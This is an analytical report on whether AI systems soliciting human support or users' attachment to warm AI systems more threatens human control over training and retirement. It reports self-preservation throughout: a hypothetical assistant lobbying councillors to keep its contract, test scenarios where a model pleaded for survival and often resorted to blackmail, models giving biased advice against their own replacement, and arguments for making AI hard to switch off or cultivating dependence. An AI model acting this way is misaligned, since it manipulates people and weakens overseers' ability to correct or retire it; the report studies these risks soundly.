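# Deliberate AI solicitation or blind selection by user attachment: which is the greater danger to human control

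## The two routes and what losing control would mean

AI systems such as chatbots and software agents stay in use because developers pay for the computers, customers subscribe, and officials sign contracts. A system is therefore more likely to last if it has human supporters, meaning people who will fund it, defend it or object to its removal. Such support can arise in two ways. In strategic solicitation, an AI system chooses what it says or does in order to win human support for its own continuation, resources or influence. In attachment-based selection, people are more likely to keep, copy and imitate the AI systems that users have grown attached to, without any system aiming at this. The dispute is over which is more likely to erode human control, the practical ability of developers, governments and the public to train, alter, restrict or retire AI systems.

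### Two assistants in one county

A hypothetical county runs two AI assistants and plans to replace both. One processes planning applications and can send email. When it finds a forwarded message about its successor, it writes to four council members, listing the applications it has cleared, warning of delays during the changeover and asking them to renew its contract. The other telephones elderly residents, reminds them about their medicines and remembers their grandchildren's names. It never asks to be kept, but when the county announces the end date, residents ring the council in tears, and the council renews its contract. A neighbouring county buys the same model because people are so fond of it, and the supplier gives the next version the same manner.

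Only the planning assistant is soliciting, but the telephone assistant still stays in use longer, gains a second customer and has a successor that resembles it.

Tests have shown behavior close to the planning assistant's. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes scenarios in which the model worked for a fictional firm and learned that a new system would replace it. The testers found that the model strongly preferred to argue for its own survival by ethical means, "such as emailing pleas to key decisionmakers".

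"Choosing" here means that the output depends on the support it can be expected to bring. It doesn't require feelings or consciousness. If a different letter would have worked better on the council, the planning assistant would have sent that one, but the telephone assistant would talk the same way even if people's fondness for it had no effect on its future. This test can be hard to apply. Tom's Guide's *'I'm not trying to convince you of anything'* (2026) reports that AI agents have begun autonomously emailing researchers about their own consciousness, and whether that is solicitation depends on what the messages are for, if anything.

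Attachment is an emotional bond that makes losing an AI system, or seeing it changed, painful to the user. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which moves people to seek comfort, from the caregiving system, which moves them to protect someone who seems vulnerable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that AI companions engage both. If so, this helps explain why people would defend a system as well as miss it.

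Influence campaigns and product features designed to keep customers can both look much like these routes. If the software's supplier had told the planning assistant to write its letters, the county would be dealing with an influence campaign, because the AI would be a tool serving the supplier's aim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its chatbot's human-like voice could promote emotional attachment in some users. A firm that adds such a voice to keep subscribers is making a product decision, which a regulator can ask it to justify.

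This second boundary is blurry. Developers usually tune their models on preferences that users express after a single interaction. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking AI appeals most over that same time span, so a developer who wants only good ratings can produce a model that people bond with. And a feature that one company designed on purpose starts to spread by selection once rivals copy it because users stayed.

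### When natural selection applies to AI

AI systems undergo selection in the literal sense if they meet the conditions that biologists set for it. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. A population will change as long as these hold. Lewontin stressed that the principles are very general: inheritance may be cultural, the reason for the different rates does not matter, and resources need not be scarce. Selection can therefore operate through human affection for some AI systems over others.

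*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. It gives three conditions for natural selection among AIs: variation, retention and differential fitness. Each condition applies to both models and personas. A model is a trained network, stored as weights, which are learned numbers that anyone who has them can run. A persona is a character that the model produces. *The persona selection model* (Anthropic, 2026) compares a language model to an actor or author who can simulate many characters, including the familiar assistant.

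Variation clearly exists, since models differ in training and tone, and one model can produce many personas depending on the user's instructions and the conversation so far.

Retention means that later versions resemble earlier ones. This happens when developers build new models from old ones, reuse data, or use distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Hendrycks points out that imitation is enough for retention, even without reproduction. A line of models or personas linked in any of these ways is a lineage. Personas can also pass from one company's models to another's through published text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training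 data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company.

Differential fitness means that people keep, copy or imitate some variants more than their rivals. Being kept is enough. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) shows that differential persistence is equivalent to Lewontin's condition of differential fitness. Usefulness is not the same as fitness. In the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the number of descendants a program has determines the course of evolution, whether or not the program serves anyone well.

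In *Selection Pressures on LM Personas*, Raymond Douglas (2025) illustrates the point with two characters. "Nova" is a common name for personas that tell users they want to keep existing and want people to spread the word. "Stella", an invented counterpart, asks the user to delete the conversation and never mention it. Personas like Stella could be appearing now without anyone knowing. People do talk about Nova, and what they say becomes training data that leads to more personas like it.

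The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for all this, shows where people come in. It splits the change in the average value of a trait between one generation and the next into two terms:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how warmly a model talks, w is its fitness, w̄ is the average fitness, and Δz is the difference in warmth between a model and its successors. The covariance term is selection, and it is positive when people keep and copy the warmer models more. The other term covers changes between a model and its successors, which for AI come largely from the developer's retraining. Suppose two models have warmth scores of 4 and 6, and the cooler one has one successor while the warmer one has three. If the successors are exact copies, average warmth rises from 5 to 5.5. If developers make every successor one point cooler than its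 predecessor, the average falls to 4.5, even though users favoured warmth just as strongly. This invented example shows that Lewontin's conditions can hold in full while the trait still moves the way developers want, but it doesn't show whether developers will keep pushing against what users like.

### The levers of control and how supporters could weaken them

Human control consists of several separate powers. The first one a developer exercises is training, which involves choosing the data and the behaviour to reward. An AI's supporters influence both, because their ratings help determine the reward and their published writing becomes part of the data. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) examined hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners had become involved with mystical chatbot personas. Many were posting long manifestos written by the AI, often explicitly to get its ideas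 into the training data for the next generation of models.

A released model is harder to change when users love it as it is. Suppose a developer finds that a popular model is sycophantic, meaning it flatters users or agrees with them against the truth or their interests. The flattery may be part of what users are attached to, in which case they will feel the fix as a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, found that the vast majority of attachment was to the AI system itself and a smaller share was to characters that users had constructed. An update can therefore disturb many users' attachments at once.

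Restriction covers conversation limits, age checks and blocked behaviour. The same researchers describe users distressed by conversation limits. Other users find ways around restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues report that companies now usually modify their public models to keep Sydney from emerging, while enthusiasts try to coax it out of Llama, whose weights anyone can download.

Retirement is a developer's withdrawal of a model from public use, whether or not the developer keeps the weights. Supporters can pressure a developer into cancelling or reversing it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025 and brought it back within days after users campaigned for its return. Some of those users felt they were losing a unique individual, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). If outsiders hold the weights, retirement ends only the official service.

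Legislation underlies all the others, because a law can require a developer to use its powers or forbid it from using them. An AI system's supporters can influence legislation by voting, and some of them hold office. Hendrycks imagines AI systems with human traits that appeal to people's compassion, until governments grant them a right against deactivation. Such a right would do more damage than any number of complaints, because no developer covered by the law could retire its systems.

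A protest is not always a loss of control, because the public is one of the parties whose control is at stake. Customers who talk a company out of a bad decision are exercising that control. Control erodes when those responsible for a system have good reason to change or withdraw it but no longer can, or when support for the system has little to do with whether it does people any good.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a formal model that bears on that last condition. AI systems in the model can use resources to help humans or to multiply. Helping leaves fewer resources for multiplying, but selection can still favour it, because systems of one lineage may all fail together and humans may choose to restore the ones that benefited them. If humans identify those systems with less than a minimum accuracy, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even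 when the AI systems cannot recover without human help. The model is about benefit rather than affection, but extending it to attachment suggests that fondness is harmless as long as people grow fond of systems that help them, and becomes a problem as they grow fond of systems that don't.

### Losing influence without a scheme

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seeking power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Economies, cultures and states, they reason, serve human interests partly because people steer them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI takes over the work, institutions will no longer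 need to keep people healthy, educated or content in order to function. Explicit control will also weaken as people's wages and bargaining power shrink. People may not be able to use their influence over one system to correct another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying, and a state that distributes the wealth from AI gains leverage over citizens who used to fund it.

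None of this requires a plot, because each firm, ministry or lonely person takes the better offer, and those who refuse fall behind those who accept.

Companionship is a small part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can supply affection and patience that many people cannot get from others, and that some people, out of self-interest, are already working to reduce the stigma of intense relationships with AI. But the main driver is competition over cost and competence, so gradual disempowerment could happen with no solicitation and hardly any attachment. The argument is relevant to this comparison because it illustrates that a lack of intent does not guarantee safety.

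*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of loss-of-control scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection is weaker against selection by user attachment, because people already form strong bonds with current systems.

### Measuring one route against the other

This report compares the two routes on five measures. Reach is how many people a route touches and how much say they have over AI; four council members may matter more than several thousand callers. Speed is how quickly the route gets better at winning support. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, provides terms for describing this. It distinguishes Darwinian evolution from Lamarckian evolution, in which successors inherit improvements their predecessors acquired, and from change that an agent directs itself. Detectability is whether an outsider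 can tell that a route is at work. Persistence is how long the support outlasts whatever produced it. Ease of correction is how hard it is for people to undo the result once they have decided to.

Four positions are open:

1. Deliberate solicitation is the greater danger, because a system that pursues support can plan, pick its targets and change its approach when one fails.
2. Attachment-based selection is the greater danger, because it works through ordinary choices and needs no AI system to intend anything.
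3. The two routes strengthen each other, so that ranking them misses most of the risk.
4. Human control of training and deployment outweighs both, because people decide which systems exist and how they behave.

Few authors compare the two routes directly, so the case for each position has to be pieced together from people who argue parts of it. Lopez comes closest, dividing the Reddit personas into "emergent parasites", patterns that happen to perpetuate themselves, and "agentic parasites", the deliberate work of an agent. Lopez thinks a mostly emergent explanation is most likely, though the evidence comes from one online subculture in 2025.

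Douglas (2026) argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the underlying pattern of information is what replicates, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona may sincerely want peaceful coexistence even though selection has shaped the pattern it belongs to for aggressive spread. If so, asking an AI system about its motives will not settle which route it is on.

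## The case that deliberate solicitation is the greater danger

If the planning assistant's letters to the four council members fail, it can write different ones. It might drop the warning about delays and tell one member how many applications from her own ward are still waiting. The telephone assistant can't adjust this way.

A system's ability to respond to failure is central to the argument that deliberate solicitation is the greater danger. Suppose a single appeal has a one-in-ten chance of winning over a particular official. If a system makes ten appeals whose outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because appeals to one person are never fully independent and officials tire of repeated requests. But a system that models its audience can learn from each refusal, so its tenth appeal should be better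 than its first.

A deployed model can also hold thousands of conversations at once and choose where to concentrate its effort. If a council is split three to three, an appeal that makes the seventh member ten points more likely to vote yes raises the contract's chance of survival by the same amount. Making a thousand callers slightly fonder of the assistant has no effect unless some of them contact the council. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an opinion essay, applies the same reasoning to the heads of AI companies, calling them the most obvious first targets, partly because people tend to think well of things they helped create.

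A misaligned system could also persuade its own auditors, a risk that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) list in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. One persuaded auditor might protect a system better than many admiring users, because the developer and the public rely on the auditor's report. Selection by user attachment is blind, so it cannot target auditors.

### Two early essays

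In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that AI could shift the balance between persuaders and their audiences well before it matched people in general ability. Many persuasion strategies work only after being refined many times on a particular kind of person, and no human persuader gets enough attempts. An AI system could draw on millions of conversations with similar people and get quick feedback, whereas past propagandists relied on noisy, delayed signals.

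Kokotajlo's example happens to involve support for AI. The system first flusters its target over a supposed prejudice against machine consciousness, then makes sympathetic remarks and changes the subject. A week later it argues for machine rights. In the example's invented numbers, half of the people who had the earlier conversation agree, compared with a baseline of a tenth.

The essay is openly speculative. Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve, and gave only a 5 per cent chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment. Kokotajlo was also writing about tools used by governments, advertisers and ideological movements. Applying the argument to strategic solicitation means treating the AI system as the user of the tools, which Kokotajlo does not do in the essay.

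*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) argues that developers might find persuasion easy to train because conversations are short and feedback is cheap. At 20 dollars an hour, 100 million dollars would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions. But Barnes also argues that evolution should have left people fairly hard to manipulate in a short exchange with someone they have no reason to trust, since our ancestors had plenty of opportunities to manipulate one another. Political canvassing, for instance, seems to have small effects.

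Barnes argued that the current limit on persuasion is personal time. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than campaigns do, and an AI system that people talk to every day could have that kind of influence without superhuman skill. In one of the essay's scenarios, a person has an even chance of forming an emotional bond with a companion bot within months, and the bot then sways their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Barnes gave a 30 per cent chance that developers could build such a bot at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

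Even so, Barnes estimated the separate threat from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of the threat from ordinary alignment failure. Once AI systems can plan over months, manipulation becomes one of several ways to gain power. A system able to cultivate supporters for a year could probably also make money or break into computers. These other abilities make solicitation more alarming, but harder to separate from the general problem of power-seeking AI.

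### Getting people to act

Neither essay could draw on experiments with modern chatbots. Three large studies have since examined overt persuasion, in which the AI openly argues for a position or a request. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute is the first author of all three.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether AI can win people's support, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments and randomly assigned each to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the suffering of mother pigs. Most participants then chatted for about seven minutes with a leading model, such as Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to get a signature without revealing that it was trying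 to persuade. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step on the petition page, including entering their name and email address.

The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave about 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organisation when given the option to switch it to another charity. Many face-to-face canvassing and messaging campaigns have done no better, although such studies vary widely.

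The models and prompts that shifted opinion most were not the ones that led the most people to sign the petition. A prompt to give facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinion and the worst for signing. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model choose among all the techniques. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who had.

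If this last result holds up, it supports the view that solicitation is the greater danger. A system seeking protection would only have to get people who already like it to write to the council, without converting its critics. But signing a petition takes a minute, the researchers paid participants to sit through the conversation, and nobody in the study had to vote against a budget or defy an employer.

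### AI against expert persuaders

A system might be good at this and still be no better than the human lobbyists, salespeople and campaigners who want the council to decide otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human without knowing which, and rated it again.

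| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

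The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

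Volume matters less for the planning assistant's letters, because a human lobbyist can also send the council a long document, and the councillors will read it at their own pace. The AI's advantage should be greatest in live conversation, especially when it holds thousands of conversations at once.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. For donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after about four and a half months. This is a serious problem for a system that needs lasting allies, since a councillor it wins over in January may have lost interest by October.

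Barnes's answer to this is that a persuader doesn't have to convince anyone permanently, only to get people to trust it and come back before the effect wears off. An assistant that a council uses every working day can do that, and it needs the support most in the week of the vote. But this answer assumes that repeated conversations sustain the effect, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

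### Choosing the message and choosing the listener

The largest of the three studies counts against a popular version of the argument, which holds that an AI system is dangerous because it can tailor its appeal to each listener. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models.

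The researchers tried three forms of personalisation. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and stated reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations paired with this information and nine further facts, such as age and political party. In the third, they used such data to train a scoring model, which picked the most persuasive reply at each turn. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation, and no method ever added more than one point.

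Other changes made more difference. Instructing a model to argue from facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different post-training (the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a mass of text) were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimate that making a model ten times larger would add about 1.6 points.

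Hackenburg and colleagues tested a cheap way to make a small model more persuasive. They took a model whose weights anyone can download, had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to change the participant's mind. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that was far larger and more expensive to run. The scoring model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations in which the researchers knew how much each person's view had changed.

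An AI system trying to win support could use some of these methods by itself, such as filling its replies with facts. But it ordinarily can't decide how its developer will train it, and someone has to collect the thousands of conversations with known outcomes that a scoring model needs.

The personalisation result shows that tailoring a message to the listener adds little, but it doesn't show whether a system gains by choosing the listener, because the researchers assigned participants at random. On the divided council, success depends on finding the seventh member, and a form letter might then do nearly as well as a tailored one. The petition results suggest that choosing whom to approach also matters with crowds, since a system would gain most from approaching people who are already on its side.

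But in the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to AI persuasion may be getting people to engage at all, rather than finding the right technique. A councillor can delete an email, for example. Systems that officials already consult don't face this obstacle, so the most dangerous solicitor may be one that people ask for advice.

### Whether AI systems ask for themselves

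In all these experiments, researchers chose the position and told the AI to persuade people of it. The case that solicitation is the greater danger also requires AI systems to seek support for themselves, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Claude Opus 4's pleas to decision-makers came in fictional scenarios built to threaten the model. Anthropic notes that earlier models had also argued for their own continuation in such tests, and that Claude Opus 4 did so more when its replacement did not share its values. In the best-known scenario, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The testers also left it only two options, accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer in charge. It often chose blackmail, and did so in most runs even when the emails described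 the successor as more capable and sharing its values. Blackmail is coercion rather than solicitation, but the result shows that a model that prefers to plead may still resort to coercion.

In the same system card, Anthropic reports that such behaviour was hard to elicit. It appeared when the context threatened the model's operation and primed it to think about self-preservation, and it didn't seem to affect the model's ordinary work, even on AI safety research. The attempts were obvious to anyone reading the transcript. An outside tester, Apollo Research, found more scheming in an early version than in any model it had studied before, but most of its test prompts told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic attributed much of the result to the early version's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, which later training reduced.

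All this makes the behaviour look more like a response to certain prompts than a standing aim. But such prompts also occur outside laboratories. A firm may well tell its sales agent to think long-term and let nothing get in the way, without considering what the agent will do when it reads about its own replacement.

Anthropic's testers also tried to get Claude Opus 4 to state its goals, for instance by writing the opening of its reasoning for it. The final model usually gave harmless goals. It also tended to mention wanting to convince people that it was conscious and to protect the rights of sentient AIs. Both aims depend on human support, but a model can repeat such themes from its training text without working towards them.

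*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) describes "retirement interviews", in which Anthropic asks a model for its perspective on its own retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. *Model Welfare*, an online summary of Anthropic's welfare tests, reports that when seven Claude versions rated their feelings about 18 topics, retirement and the lack of a say over successors got the lowest scores. It also reports that retirement was acceptable to the model if Anthropic archived the weights instead of deleting them. Training shapes these answers, and answering a developer's questions is not a solicitation campaign. But the interviews would give a model that wanted to influence its retirement an approved way to reach the people who decide.

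Newer assessments of overall risk differ slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment harm from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. Neither assessment is specifically about pleading.

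### Advice on one's own replacement

Researchers learn little by asking a model whether it wants to survive if its developer has trained it to say no. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for inconsistent advice. They wrote a program that generated 1,000 scenarios, each giving test scores for a deployed system and for a possible replacement that was up to five percentage points better on average. Every model advised on each scenario twice, once in the role of the deployed system and once as the replacement.

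A model can reasonably recommend keeping the old system in both roles, if the gain seems too small to justify the trouble, or upgrading in both. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it is the old system, and recommends the new one when it is the new one. If its recommendations depended only on the scores, the rate would be close to zero.

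Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40 per cent. GPT-5.2-Chat scored 61.3 per cent and a fast version of Grok 4 scored 77.7, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5. In the deployed role, biased models brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs in the other role. The bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better. Six models still had rates between 31 and 78 per cent when the scenario described the deployed system as a known security risk, which is when an official would most need honest advice.

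The models could simply have been playing the role they were given. Migliarini and colleagues partly addressed this by having models judge the same scenarios as outsiders. Answers in the replacement role tended to match the outsider's, and most of the distortion came from the deployed role. But adding one sentence telling a Qwen model to accept replacement cut its bias rate from 76.6 per cent to 32.1, and the rate for a version that reasons at length before answering fell from 33.2 to 3.2. The researchers take the remaining 32 per cent as a sign that the bias competes with instructions. So large a drop from one sentence also suggests that much of the bias depends on how the prompt frames the role.

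When the test used real product names and published scores, the pattern looked more like a preference for models from the same family. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89 per cent of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, despite Claude's stronger results. If models gave real customers such advice, it would benefit their family more than the models themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault. It agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with lower scores, so its low rate of refusal may reflect deference rather than good judgement.

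The reason for the bias hardly matters to officials who rely on the advice, but it does matter for deciding whether this is strategic solicitation. The experiment shows that a model's advice changes with its position, but not that the model would try another argument if the first one failed, the ability that is supposed to make solicitation so dangerous. There is a related dispute about tests of resistance to shutdown, over whether models are protecting themselves or merely following conflicting instructions.

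### A chatbot with a backer

The best-known case outside the laboratory of a chatbot receiving money from a supporter is Truth Terminal, which Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, ran on the social network X. In July 2024 the American investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after a public exchange of messages. The chatbot's text helped to attract the money, so the case shows that a rich person will fund an AI persona. But Ayrey had trained the model, set up its account and approved its posts, which makes the case poor evidence that an AI system can find and win over a backer on its own.

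Solicitation need not be common to do harm. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a plea for the system's survival, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce a thousand pleas daily. But most would reach people with no say over whether the system survives, and a chatbot that starts afresh with each user couldn't learn from the refusals. The argument fits agents much better than chatbots. An agent that has email, remembers who turned it down and works for months on the same task could do what the planning assistant does in the county example.

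## The case that attachment-based selection is the greater danger

The telephone assistant in the county example kept its contract and gained a second customer without asking anyone for support. People who fear attachment-based selection more than solicitation think the same can happen across the industry.

Proponents of this view describe a loop that begins when developers release models that differ in warmth and some users bond with the warmer ones. Those users keep paying, talk for longer and tell their friends. The developer sees which model kept customers and makes the next one just as warm, while rivals copy it. The next generation is therefore warmer, and more people bond with it.

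An invented example suggests that the loop is weak if attached users only stay with a model, but much stronger if they also recruit others. Suppose a warm model and a cool one each start the year with 100,000 users, and 10 per cent of the warm model's users bond with it, compared with 4 per cent of the cool one's. Over the year, 95 per cent of bonded users stay, compared with 70 per cent of everyone else. The warm model ends the year with 72,500 users and the cool one with 71,000, a lead of about 2 per cent. If each bonded user also brings in one new customer, the totals are 82,500 and 75,000, a lead of 10 per cent.

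### Hard to switch off

Hendrycks asks which traits would help an AI system spread, whoever built it. Three such traits are being useful, merely seeming useful, and being hard to switch off. People are much more likely to deactivate a system that is easy to switch off than one tightly bound up with daily operations, so the second kind stays in use. Hendrycks suggests that an AI system could become hard to switch off by arguing that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable, or by making its operators depend on it for their wellbeing, success or basic needs.

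An AI that argues against being switched off comes close to solicitation, but dependence can arise without any solicitation. Hendrycks stresses that selfish behaviour, defined as behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, requires no intent. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow may eat it. Flukes that had this effect on ants left more descendants, so the trait spread without any planning by the fluke.

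Emotional attachment plays only a small part in that paper, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give it more attention in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They expect people to form emotional connections with AI systems that are charming, attractive or funny, that emulate dead relatives, or that imitate sentience by saying "ouch!" or pleading not to be turned off. Any suggestion of destroying these systems would then cause outrage, and some people would preserve them, protect them or grant them rights. They compare this with social media, where platforms drop the formats that fail to hold attention and refine the ones that do, a pattern they call "survival of the most addictive".

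A plea not to be turned off sounds like deliberate solicitation, and it may be impossible to tell from a single transcript whether it is. But under selection, the plea spreads if people respond to it, regardless of how the model first came to make it.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found that companions' expressions of vulnerability often intensified the bond. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions told them they were needed, and that this made them feel responsible for the companion's emotional well-being. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture". A user who wants to leave has to give up a source of comfort and walk away from something that seems to be in distress. But these accounts come from people who already had AI companions, so they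 can't show how many ordinary users would react this way.

### Why a lack of intent might be worse

The case that blind selection is a greater danger than solicitation uses Hendrycks's premises, but he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. He writes that the problem becomes especially hazardous if AI systems intend to act selfishly, and contrasts such systems with the radiation from a nuclear meltdown, which spreads but doesn't work against the people trying to contain it.

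The first argument is that attachment-based selection is harder to detect than deliberate solicitation. A system that is soliciting support has a plan, which may show up in its reasoning or its messages. The telephone assistant's records contain reminders about medicines and talk about grandchildren, so an auditor could read all of them and find nothing to report.

There is also no obvious person to stop. The residents enjoy their calls, the council listens to its voters, and the supplier sells what its customers ask for. Each makes an ordinary choice that most people would defend, and the harm appears only when thousands of such choices add up, much as in gradual disempowerment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people tend to choose whatever is most useful and convenient at the time, and that companies in a race select the most competitive systems rather than the least selfish.

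The pressure also returns after each correction. Suppose users' preferences raise average warmth by half a point in every generation, as they did for one generation in the earlier Price equation example. If developers cut warmth by two points once, it returns to its previous level in four generations. To hold it steady, they would have to cut half a point every generation, and a developer that stopped would gain customers from the rest.

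Solicitation differs less from attachment-based selection than this suggests. If training rewards a disposition to plead for support, a developer that removes the disposition once will have to remove it again. The calculation also relies on the false assumption that users always prefer more warmth.

### Turning warmth up and down

People who talk to warm chatbots may have been lonely or affectionate to begin with, so surveys of users can't show whether the warmth caused the bond. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a steering vector for the downloadable model Llama-3.1-70B, which is a list of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity as it processed text. They trained it on pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding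 it.

Adding the vector once (a setting of +1) produced a sociable model that joked, talked about itself and claimed to have emotions and experiences. Subtracting it once (−1) produced a cold, formal model. The researchers also used half the vector in each direction and the unaltered model, for five settings in all. They steered the model instead of telling it to be warm because users can talk a model out of such an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different tone, the steered model hardly changed.

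The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five settings. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half discussed government policy. At the end, they rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, from 0 to 100. Those who used a warm setting scored 5.83 percentage points higher than those who used a cold one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.20 to 8.46. In a separate study in which people had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on this measure a month later.

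In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. They never found the warm models noticeably more helpful, and a month of use brought no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health. Yet users of the warm models reported about 6 points more sadness when each week's conversations ended. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern.

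Customers who stay with an AI companion because leaving hurts look the same in the sales figures as customers who stay because it helps them, which is a problem for anyone who trusts the market to select good companions.

The effects were largest at the half-strength warm setting (+0.5). At full strength, the model put people off, and both attachment and interest in future companionship were lower. Selection by attachment should therefore favour moderate warmth and push models back if they pass the peak, which rules out a runaway loop in which models become ever more effusive. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, which leaves some room for further warming. Users may not notice the problem, since many people would regard moderate warmth as good manners.

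Participants who had used warm models were also slightly more inclined, by about 5 points, to believe that AI really is conscious, although most still did not believe it. A shift like this could matter if legislators ever consider a right against deactivation.

None of these effects is large, and nobody in the trial had to pay, protest or vote. People can also want AI companionship without being loyal to one model, and someone who is happy with any chatbot gives the warm ones no advantage. There is some evidence of loyalty to specific models. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user who found strong, recognisable personalities in three OpenAI models.

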